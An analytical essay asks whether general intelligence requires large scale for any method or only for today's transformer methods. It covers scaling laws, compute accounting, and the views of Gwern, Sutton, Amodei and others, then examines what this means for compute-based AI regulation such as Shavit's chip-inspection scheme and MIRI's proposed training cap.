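# Does General Intelligence Need Scale, or Do Only Today's Methods Need It?

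## The two claims and the ways of measuring scale

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with about the breadth of ability that a person has, unlike programs that only play chess or only recognise faces. The closest systems so far are large language models, which learn by predicting what comes next in enormous bodies of text. Developers have improved them in large part by making them bigger. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and could pick up new tasks from a handful of written examples. Developers have since continued to use more computation and data.

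Many people conclude from that record that general intelligence needs scale. They may mean that any system built the way engineers build them today needs enormous resources to reach general intelligence (the current-methods claim), or they may mean that every possible system does, whatever its design (the any-method claim), which is a much stronger claim. Ordinary phrasing can fit either one. For example, *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, calls scale "a necessary and essential component" but denies that it is sufficient, and a reader could take "necessary" either way.

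Both claims differ from what researchers usually call the scaling hypothesis, which is about whether scale is sufficient. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes it as the view that more model size, data and compute, perhaps with some refinement of the architecture, will yield systems approaching general intelligence. Scale could be sufficient but not necessary, if some small system would also work, or necessary but not sufficient, if something else is missing too. The hypothesis also has "weak" and "strong" versions, which writers define differently. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use "weak" for the claim that a model's error falls as a power law in compute and "strong" for the claim that new abilities unexpectedly appear as the error falls. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, uses the same terms for a disagreement over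 how many new algorithms AGI still requires. Neither set of definitions includes an estimate of the minimum scale needed.

### How today's systems learn

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its parameters are the numbers in those operations that training can change. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe the training loop. The parameters start at random values, the network predicts a held-back piece of the data, a loss function scores the error, and a learning rule adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The loop repeats until some stopping point, and engineers then measure the loss on data the network has never seen. For a language model, the held-back piece is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "the cat jumped on the", the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the loss is high if it gave the actual next token a low probability.

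Nearly all current systems learn by gradient descent. The training program uses calculus to find, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss on the current batch of examples. It then moves every parameter a small step in its direction and repeats this with the next batch. Because gradient descent uses only the local slope, it may never reach a good solution that no downhill path leads to, even if that solution is small.

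Almost every leading language model is a transformer. For each position in a text, a transformer computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and draws information from them accordingly, an operation called attention. During training it processes all the positions in a text at once, which suits parallel hardware. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which transformers displaced in language work, reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, erasing and rewriting parts of it at each step. Because the LSTM has a different design but is also trained by gradient descent, it is a useful test of whether the need for scale changes with the design.

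### Counting compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a decimal point, and Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) gives it as the main unit for training compute. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, a speed. People mix the two up constantly.) Researchers also quote compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Brown and colleagues put GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the conversion is

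3,640 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

They derive the same number in their appendix by counting operations per parameter. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token that passes through the network. Including the backward pass, which computes the gradients, triples this to 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Multiplying this by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens gives about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The count leaves out the attention operation, which they put at less than a tenth of the total.

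Such figures are estimates. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of well-known training runs, counted operations where a publication gave enough detail. Otherwise it multiplied chip time by an assumed utilisation of about a third, and it aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 or 3. It estimated that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, so GPT-3 took roughly 40,000 times as much.

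A model is trained once, but running it takes compute every time someone uses it. By the count above, GPT-3 needs 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, or about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Its training run used as much compute as processing about 900 billion tokens would.

### Scaling laws and the shortest program

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements of loss at different sizes. The usual form is

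L = L0 + a·C^(-b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute (parameters or data can take its place), a and b are fitted constants, and L0 is a floor that no amount of scale removes. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that this form fits transformers trained on images, video and mathematics problems. They read L0 as the unpredictability of the data itself, which would defeat even a perfect model, and the second term as the distance that still separates the model from the truth. That reading assumes that an infinitely large transformer with infinite data could model the data exactly.

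The exponent b determines how much compute a given improvement requires. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a family of small modern transformers and fitted b = 0.093 and a = 86.2, with a floor of L0 = 1.9. With an exponent that small, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute (2 raised to the power 1/0.093). Solving the formula for compute gives C = (a / (L − L0))^(1/b), so with these values a loss 2.5 above the floor requires roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

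That last figure is a small-scale version of the current-methods claim, with a loss in place of general intelligence. It means that models of this family, trained by this recipe, need about that much compute to reach that loss. The fit describes only the family that the researchers measured, and another design has its own a and b. A scaling law can therefore give direct evidence of what transformers need, but no evidence about learners in general. A loss is also not an ability, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that the fitted curves would matter little if lower loss didn't bring better abilities.

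To make claims about every possible algorithm, we need a measure of size that applies to all of them. The standard one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object.

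No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice people prove bounds on it. The length of any working program is an upper bound. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the shortest program that behaves exactly like GPT-3 is at most about 2.8 trillion bits long, plus a little code to do the arithmetic. Nobody knows how much shorter it could be. The measure also ignores running time, so a program of a few pages counts as small even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

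### One form for both claims

Both claims fit a single template:

*For every system in class M that reaches target G, the scale of that system is at least S.*

The two claims can use the same target, threshold and resource for measuring scale, and differ only in M. In the table below, "compact" means below S.

| Claim | Class M | One system that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Current-methods claim | Transformers trained by gradient descent | A compact transformer, trained by gradient descent, that reaches G |
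| Foreseeable-methods claim | Today's methods plus any that people are likely to find within a stated period | A compact system that reaches G by a method from that set |
| Any-method claim | Every possible system | A compact system of any kind that reaches G |

The any-method claim implies the current-methods claim, because transformers are among the possible systems, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a proof that no transformer trained by gradient descent can reach G with less than 10^26 FLOP would not rule out a different design that could.

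A counterexample to the any-method claim need not refute the current-methods claim. Suppose a large transformer, working as a programmer, wrote a short program of a new kind that turned out to be generally intelligent. This would refute the any-method claim but not the current-methods claim, because the short program isn't a transformer. A compact transformer that was generally intelligent would refute all three claims. A long run of successful large transformers adds little support for the any-method claim, since they are all the same narrow kind of system.

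Let S*(M) be the least scale at which any system in M reaches G. Enlarging a class cannot raise its minimum, so S*(all) ≤ S*(foreseeable) ≤ S*(today). Nobody knows any of the three values, and the main dispute is over how far apart they are. Anyone who thinks S*(all) and S*(today) are nearly equal is committed to the striking view that transformers can reach general intelligence at close to the smallest scale possible for any method.

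If no system in M can reach G, a claim that follows the template is vacuously true. A critic who thinks transformers will never be generally intelligent must therefore accept the current-methods claim, read literally, at every threshold. To make the claim interesting, its advocate has to add that some transformer does reach G, which reintroduces the sufficiency claim.

Most practical decisions depend on the middle claim. Knowing that a compact algorithm exists mathematically is of little use to a forecaster if nobody finds it for three centuries. Even among neural networks, a small model can exist without being easy to find. *The Scaling Hypothesis* states that small models with the performance of large ones "provably" exist, and asks why anyone then needs to train the large ones. The middle claim is also harder to state precisely than the claims on either side of it, because "likely to find"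 is a matter of probability and the period has to be specified.

The evidence is mixed on whether finding better methods requires large amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most valuable improvements may look modest at small scale, so a shortage of compute would slow the search for better methods as well as their use. If so, the methods people are likely to find are mostly ones that large compute budgets revealed. But the original transformer took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. OpenAI lists it with several other important results that needed very little compute, including the Adam optimiser, now a standard refinement of gradient descent, at under 0.0007. These figures cover only the reported training runs and leave out any earlier failed attempts, so they understate the compute behind the discoveries. They still suggest that a small experiment can uncover a new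 method, even if its full value only becomes clear later.

### What has to be fixed before either claim can be tested

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that nobody can falsify the emergent-abilities version of the scaling hypothesis, because its advocates don't say in advance which abilities will appear and when. The claims about necessary scale could also be unfalsifiable unless their advocates specify which resource they mean, what the threshold is, where one method ends and another begins, what counts as general intelligence, and what date the claim applies to.

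The resources trade off against one another, so a system can be small by one measure and large by another. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models, which generate long stretches of intermediate text before they answer, brought about the same improvement as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with substantially more compute needed for each use. In the extreme case where running time doesn't count, a system can reach the best possible answers by brute force, without learning anything, according to a theorem stated informally in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025).

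In distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model has few parameters and may itself take little compute to train, but it couldn't exist without the large one. Whether it refutes a claim about training compute depends on whether the compute used to train the large one is included. It should be if the question is what it takes to produce such a system from nothing, but not if the question is how small a general system can be.

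The threshold S has to be a number, not a word like "enormous", because both claims are trivially true if S is low enough. A general system that took 10^21 FLOP to train would refute a threshold set at GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 but not one set at 10^20. The implication between the claims also holds only for the same S. A proof that every possible system needs at least 10^15 FLOP would show that transformers need at least 10^15, but it would not support a floor of 10^25. Treating a small universal lower bound as support for a large one is the easiest mistake to make with such bounds, since small ones are much easier to prove.

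Where to draw the boundary of "today's methods" is partly a choice. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it holds far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for successful attempts instead of on text to imitate. Both normally keep the transformer and gradient descent, so both count as current under the definition above. A definition limited to GPT-3's exact recipe would exclude them, and the claim would then cover almost nothing that anyone still builds. If the definition covered all neural networks trained by gradient descent, it would include LSTMs.

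A stipulated definition of today's methods, such as transformers trained by gradient descent, is cruder than one based on compute-equivalent gain but probably serves better. Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one. It might give a less arbitrary test, in which two recipes count as the same method if the factor stays constant as compute grows. The transformers that Gundlach and colleagues built with older components scale almost exactly as their modern ones do, so the two would count as the same method. But in the same analysis, changing only how developers split compute between parameters and data brings a gain that grows at large scale, and few people would call that a different method.

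The main choice in defining general intelligence is between human-range performance and efficiency at learning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the leading psychometric theory of human cognition, weights each at 10 per cent and adapts human tests to measure them. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system can be far ahead of people in some fields and still fall short of AGI, because a score of 100 per cent requires full marks in all ten abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises this definition for not stating whether performance that a user has to prompt is enough.

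François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated range of tasks. Chollet gives little weight to skill alone, because a developer can produce it with unlimited hand-coded knowledge or training data. He also rejects general intelligence in any absolute sense. People easily find near-optimal short routes through a small set of points but do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route, so human intelligence is also general only over a limited range of tasks.

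This choice affects the logic of the claims as well as their difficulty. The target that Hendrycks and colleagues set does not depend on how a system acquired its abilities, so how much data it needed remains an empirical question. On Chollet's definition, the data are part of the score. If pretraining text counts as experience, a system that needed trillions of words ranks lower for that reason, and the claim that every high-scoring system must have consumed an enormous amount of data comes close to contradicting itself. A target of absolute generality, over every conceivable task, would be worse still, because presumably no system reaches it and both claims would be vacuously true.

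The date matters because methods change. Ten years ago, "today's methods" for language would have meant LSTMs. Only the any-method claim needs no date, because the set of possible algorithms is the same every year. Rates of improvement also depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with increasing compute, gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM and nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer. An annual rate of decline in the compute needed for some ability therefore means little without a stated baseline.

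## What scaling advocates and compute rules assume

People who want AI models to keep growing and people who want governments to limit that growth often cite the same few texts. Those texts mainly address whether scale is sufficient, and some of the writers have changed their minds. The any-method claim hardly appears in this literature. People who propose rules on training compute have the greatest need for a claim that scale is necessary, and the foreseeable-methods claim is the one they need.

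### Gwern on why networks have to be large

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 in response to GPT-3, describes what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. On this view, once engineers find an architecture they can enlarge uniformly, such as attention, they only have to train larger and larger networks on enough varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour appears because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. The hypothesis is that scaling is sufficient for this behaviour, not that it is necessary.

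His main argument starts from how well people can predict text. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning vocabulary brings it down to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. (Gwern gives these figures as illustrations, from his experience with small networks.) People need about 0.7. The abilities that seem most like intelligence reduce the number of bits very little. Always getting gendered pronouns right, instead of guessing them, would reduce it by less than 0.02 bits per character. So he concludes that a model that closes the last part of the gap with people must have learned a great deal about logic, physical objects and other people's motives, since nothing simpler would predict the rare, hard cases.

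This argument applies to any predictor, whether or not it is a transformer, and gives no estimate of the resources a predictor would need to get that far. Gwern had never found it convincing, partly for that reason. Other algorithms solve AI in theory but would need computers bigger than the universe. Text prediction might have been another, or it might have needed more text than exists. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving at about the rate researchers had forecast from smaller models, which is evidence about transformers in particular.

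Gwern also explains why networks have to be big. The parts of a network that memorise examples or pick up superficial patterns learn fastest, he says. The space a network needs for a general addition procedure could probably hold tens of thousands of worked sums instead, so on a small dataset memorising them works better. GPT-3's training text contained far more arithmetic than could be memorised in that space, and eventually the simplest way to predict all of it was to learn addition. Gwern thinks something similar happened with learning new tasks from examples, and that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was too small or too briefly trained to learn this way.

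If Gwern is right, training has to be large to find a program that can itself be small. The procedure for addition takes up little room, but gradient descent needs billions of examples to learn it instead of a lookup table. A learner more strongly biased toward short programs might find the same procedure from a handful of sums. The explanation therefore supports the current-methods claim and gives some reason to doubt the any-method claim. It is a conjecture, though, and Gwern says researchers still heavily debate these questions.

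In a footnote, Gwern estimates the scale that human-level text prediction might take. He guesses that GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a person and applies the scaling formula for GPT-3's family of models, in which the loss is 2.57·C^(-0.048), with C in petaflop/s-days. Halving GPT-3's loss on that curve takes 2.2 million times its compute, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. Gwern calls the extrapolation irresponsible, and the answer does depend heavily on the exponent. Using 0.06 instead of 0.048 lowers the factor to about 120,000. Still, few people have tried to give S a value, and this one is for transformers on one curve. Gwern didn't treat it as permanent either, since he assumed that the cost of a fixed level of performance would keep halving every 16 months. That would take a model of this kind from around $10 trillion in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2038.

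He doesn't think that transformers are essential. Recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, probably would have worked too, though training large ones costs much more. But he doubts that anyone can go straight to the small models that he says provably exist, and in another footnote he describes attempts to build small models without first building big ones as increasingly futile. He expects starting with big models to work better because distillation can shrink a trained model to a fraction of its size, sometimes a hundredth, and because a second attempt usually costs less than the first. His example is OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2. After settling the design, OpenAI trained a second version from scratch, which needed only 20 per cent of the training and won 98 per cent of its games against the original. OpenAI couldn't have started with that version, because the design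 came out of the first run.

This is close to a foreseeable-methods claim, except that only the first system of its kind needs the scale and later ones need less. The support is thin, consisting of one game and Gwern's impression of how a line of research was going in 2020.

Gwern also describes a "weak scaling hypothesis", which he ascribes to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On this view, researchers have to find the right algorithms by reproducing the mammalian brain module by module. The modules will be "extremely large & expensive by contemporary standards", and big computers also help researchers find them. The weak hypothesis therefore holds that scale is necessary for brain-like systems that people assemble from parts, but denies that enlarging one simple design would be sufficient. This is Gwern's reading of other people's views, chiefly those of Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind.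 Gwern wasn't sure that Shane Legg, another of its founders, agreed.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Gwern treats the scaling hypothesis and the "bitter lesson" as closely related, and many people use the second to defend the first. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost out in 1997 to deep search on special hardware. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words and of the vocal tract, and deep learning has since relied even less on human knowledge.

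Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a research project, the available compute is roughly fixed, and building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve. Over a longer period, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Sutton compares methods as compute grows, but he doesn't estimate how much compute any level of ability requires. A small learning program that became generally intelligent on a cheap computer wouldn't contradict him, provided it had learned its knowledge rather than having it written in.

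Sutton describes the contents of minds as "tremendously, irredeemably complex", but this doesn't show that every intelligent system has to be large. He advises building in only the methods that can find this complexity, and such a method can be short. The resulting system might have a compact program and still need a long period of learning and a large store of what it has learned. That depends on how much a general intelligence has to know, whether or not it is a transformer.

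Six years later, Sutton was critical of language models. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to him that people had used the essay to justify scaling them up. Sutton said it was an open question whether they were a case of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and their data are limited to what the internet holds. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to perform much better and be "much more scalable". Language models would then be another example of a method built on human knowledge losing to one that scales better. Patel suggested starting with a language model and adding experience afterwards. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people get locked into it.

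Sutton therefore denies that today's methods are sufficient, and the successors he has in mind could use even more compute. They wouldn't necessarily need it, because a scalable method is one that improves with more resources, whether the minimum it requires is large or small.

Patel also asked Sutton whether hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile after AGI, when there might be millions of AI researchers whose numbers grow as fast as compute does. Sutton doubted the premise, but he called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it needn't hold for the next 70 years. Patel's question raises a problem for the foreseeable-methods claim, because which methods people are likely to find depends on who is looking. A very large automated workforce might find compact designs that human researchers never would.

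### Amodei, Sutskever and the sceptics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held his 2017 hypothesis, which he had written up as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said it wasn't about language models in particular. According to a listener's notes on the interview, *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, the hypothesis is that raw compute, data and an objective that scales matter more than clever methods. According to the same notes, he also claimed that reinforcement learning now shows the same steady gains from scale that pretraining did.

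Of these views, Amodei's bears most directly on whether scale is necessary. If clever methods hardly matter, none will save much compute, and S*(foreseeable) is close to S*(today). But his ranking could be right about every method tried so far and wrong about the rest. It could also be right while methods improve a great deal. If all the leading developers soon adopt each improvement, their models at any one time will differ mostly in compute and data, even though each needs far less of both than its predecessors did to reach the same performance.

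Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, once said that the ideas behind neural networks already existed and that what they lacked was a lot of data, a lot of compute, and the conviction that the combination would work. He was claiming that, for neural networks, these were both necessary and sufficient. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly say that the basic algorithms of deep learning existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with bigger datasets and better parallel hardware. By 2025 Sutskever had revised his claim of sufficiency. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and as saying that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He now thinks that new ideas are necessary and expects researchers to look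 for them with large machines, but he doesn't say that a general system must itself be large.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, also says that scaling language models alone won't produce human-level AI. Gwern had described Hassabis as believing that intelligence needs many separate algorithms, but Hassabis is now less definite. He thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and gives about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

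LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings change and what their actions will do. David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning, has raised more than $1 billion for a company that will train agents entirely on their own experience. Transformer predicts that world models will need far more data than they have now before they improve as much as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Budgets are only weak evidence of what a general system requires, but they suggest the founders don't expect to build one with modest computing power.

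Many sceptics of scaling still accept that current methods need it, at least for data. A common complaint is that today's systems learn too slowly. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of a learner driver with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. Anyone who objects to that gap assumes that present training needs an enormous amount of experience and that some other kind of learning would need much less.

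### Which of these claims a result could refute

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version holds that loss follows a power law in compute, and published exponents for different tasks run from about −0.07 to −0.35. This version is easy to falsify, since it would be false if loss stopped falling as compute rose, as critics often predict. Scaling advocates connect lower loss with better abilities through compression. They think that a model can predict unseen text well only by finding the regularities that produced it. Sutskever goes further and says that predicting the next token well requires understanding the underlying reality.

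Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define an emergent ability as one that appears both suddenly and unpredictably, so the strong version rules out forecasts by definition. The suddenness may come from the scoring. They cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which the GPT models' arithmetic seems to improve suddenly when only fully correct answers count. The jump disappears when the score measures how many tokens must change to correct the answer.

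Scoring matters for setting a minimum scale, S. If an ability really did appear suddenly at some scale, that scale would be a natural choice for S. But if the ability improves smoothly, smaller models already have some of it, and S depends on where one puts the pass mark.

The claim that general intelligence needs scale can be easier to falsify than the claim that a compact general algorithm exists. If its advocates specify a target capability and a threshold of scale, one counterexample is enough. But after every failed search for a compact algorithm, a defender can reply that nobody has looked in the right place. The poor record of small systems so far is therefore only slight evidence that no such algorithm exists, though it is better evidence against expecting to find one soon.

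### Shavit's premise

Wrongly assuming that general intelligence needs scale would do more damage to compute regulation than to any of these forecasts. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system that governments could use to check that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the network weights held in their memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the saved weights match a recorded run that the rules allow. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

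In an appendix, Shavit states the premise of the whole design, which is that the most advanced models need very large training runs now and will continue to need them. Shavit acknowledges "intense disagreement" in the field about how important large-scale training is and how long it will stay important.

The arithmetic of the inspections makes the dependence on this premise concrete. Suppose that a forbidden run needs H FLOP, that each chip performs a FLOP per day, that the run lasts T days and that the developer owns C chips. The run then occupies a fraction of the chips equal to

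q = H / (a·T·C)

If every chip in the run has saved a copy of its weights, the chance that s randomly chosen chips all miss the run is (1 − q)^s. To catch it with probability p, inspectors have to sample

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips. A run on 1 per cent of the chips takes about 230 inspections to catch nine times out of ten. If a better training method cuts H to a tenth, the same model occupies 0.1 per cent of the chips, and the number rises to about 2,300. (Shavit's full formula also allows for chips that haven't saved a copy and for repeated rounds of inspection.)

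Shavit expects H to fall as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper, and suggests that regulators could gradually extend the rules to smaller quantities of chips. But some hardware would remain unmonitored. The design leaves out consumer graphics cards, because policing them would mean watching what people do on their own computers. It also can't cover all of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that manufacturers had already sold, many of them without the necessary security features. Anyone who can train a dangerous model on this hardware escapes inspection. So the scheme depends on the foreseeable-methods claim, with S above what unmonitored hardware can do, for as long as the rules are meant to last. It doesn't depend on the any-method claim, because a compact algorithm does no harm if nobody finds it.

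Shavit's reasons do not fully support the premise. Most recent breakthroughs came from larger models or more data, but this is evidence only about transformers and related models. Some abilities, such as reasoning in written steps, seemed to appear only at the largest scales, though such findings can disappear when the scoring changes. Shavit also cites Sutton, whose argument is about which methods do best as compute grows. Rising investment by AI firms does suggest that insiders expect the best models to need more compute, but not that they expect today's abilities to keep needing as much as they do now.

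The last two reasons better support a different premise, about relative ability. If extra compute helps every method, whoever uses the most will tend to have the most capable model. Shavit moves between the two premises when he describes the most advanced models as "thus most dangerous". If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, monitoring the largest runs makes sense even as the compute needed for a given capability falls. But some dangers depend on a fixed level of ability. Shavit's own example, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, is just as harmful once such models are ordinary and cheap to train. He also concedes that developers can often reach any one narrow capability with much less compute.

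### A cap of 10^24 FLOP

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI recommends limiting training runs to 10^24 FLOP, about three times what GPT-3 used. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, MIRI also states that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given capability falls threefold each year.

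Taken together, these two numbers give the cap an expiry date. If a dangerous system would need S FLOP when the treaty begins, and the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the system comes within the cap after

t = log(S / 10^24) / log(r)

years. Forethought gives 10^26 FLOP as the present size of the largest runs, and a system that needed that much would fit under the cap in a little over four years at the drafters' rate.

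The drafters respond by also prohibiting research on better algorithms, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". In the template's terms, the prohibition is meant to stop the class of methods from growing. If it worked perfectly, the drafters would need only the current-methods claim, with a threshold above 10^24 FLOP for superintelligence. The less well it works, the more they have to rely on the foreseeable-methods claim. Their own figure of threefold a year implies that this claim fails within a few years for any S close to the cap.

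Forethought, a research organisation, replies that the threefold figure is probably too high for a world with a cap, because many past improvements helped more at larger scales. For example, a new algorithm might be worth a factor of 2 in compute at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. Researchers who measured progress while training runs were growing credited the new algorithms with the whole gain, though much of it would not have appeared without the extra compute. From experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 or 8 months on the usual accounting. The table applies both rates to the cap.

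| FLOP needed when the cap begins | Years until it fits under 10^24, if the requirement falls threefold a year | Years until it fits, if the requirement halves every 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 10^28 | 8.4 | 14.4 |
| 10^30 | 12.6 | 21.6 |

The slower rate gains three to nine years, but the starting value, which nobody knows, matters at least as much. The 13-month figure is also only a rough guide to what would happen under a cap. It comes from a level of compute a million times smaller than 10^24 FLOP, and nearly all of the progress it reflects came from the single step from the LSTM to the transformer. Without that step the halving time would be much longer, which would make the cap look even better. However, developers under a cap would keep every improvement they already know about, with whatever benefit it gives at 10^24 FLOP.

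A more basic difficulty is that these estimates are about pretraining loss, but what matters for a treaty is what systems can do. Forethought concedes that the evidence is much less clear for abilities. The largest recent gains have probably come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and nobody has measured how the value of that technique changes with compute. There are hints that it works poorly on small models, which would fit the argument. The author thinks such techniques probably depend strongly on scale but says there is no conclusive evidence.

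If Forethought is right, a cap alone would stay effective for longer than the drafters feared, which weakens the case for prohibiting research. But its evidence is about how fast compute requirements fall, and doesn't establish that 10^24 FLOP is too little for a dangerous system. An algorithm that is worth 1,000 times more at large scale makes large scale more attractive and widens the gap between developers who obey the cap and those who don't, but a developer who obeys still gets whatever the algorithm is worth at 10^24 FLOP. So the treaty also depends on the assumption that no method likely to be found in the meantime can reach superintelligence within the cap, and scale-dependence only partly supports that assumption.

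The same reasoning counts against the reverse policy, in which compute grows and governments hold back algorithms. Forethought's example is AI 2040, a plan under which training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035 while algorithmic progress slows down. More compute makes scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would by now beat an LSTM by so much that someone would surely notice. More compute might also make new kinds of improvement possible. Forethought thinks a burst of automated research at 10^32 FLOP might find many algorithms that aren't available at 10^27. It is therefore unsure which way scale-dependence should shift forecasts. Past progress looks slower after accounting for growing compute, but it also becomes a poorer guide to what researchers would find at an untried scale.

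## Arguments that any mind needs great resources, and the replies

The case for compute rules requires only a claim about the methods people are likely to find. A smaller literature, dating to the 1970s, concerns minds in general. It rarely gives a numerical threshold, and the resource in dispute varies among processing speed, stored knowledge, energy and training compute.

Some people who think a compact mind is possible doubt that anyone will find one soon. They reject the claim that every method needs great resources but accept that foreseeable methods do. Others expect someone to find a compact mind soon. They have to reject both claims, because a compact mind can be found only if it is possible.

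### Processing power

Hans Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford when he concluded that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, reached that figure by two routes. One starts from the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a million-pixel image. The visual cortex is roughly a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges, and the eye handles about ten images a second. That makes 10,000 operations on whole images every second. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research, needed 160 seconds for one of them even with carefully hand-written code, so it fell short by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. (Moravec then took off a factor of ten, because a computer needn't apply every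 operation to every part of the picture.)

Moravec's other calculation measures how quickly a system can move between states. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off once a millisecond, the brain produces up to 4 × 10^13 bits a second. He estimated that the PDP-10 computer produced at most 10^7 bits a second. Both calculations assume that the brain wastes little of its machinery. Moravec thought this likely, because surplus neurons use energy and the nervous systems that biologists had mapped looked efficient.

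He still wrote that physics presumably allows something functionally equivalent to a human being but "vastly smaller and more efficient", which evolution hasn't had the time or space to find. His reason is that the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. A design with 30 two-way choices, for example, has 2^30 variants, or about a billion. A designer who settles ten choices at a time has to try only 3 × 2^10, or about 3,000, but will probably end up with something bulkier than the best design. Evolution worked in stages like this, from proteins to cells to organs, and so do engineers.

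Moravec thought a machine with only ten thousand superconducting gates and a trillion bits of slower storage could probably match a human nervous system, but that the people and computers available couldn't design one within the next few years. So he denied that every method needs great resources, and claimed only that the methods foreseeable in those few years did. Computers were getting cheaper so fast that he expected a million dollars to buy human equivalence in about ten years. Until then, he wanted researchers to get more computing power, try brute force, and refine the results afterwards, as aircraft designers had.

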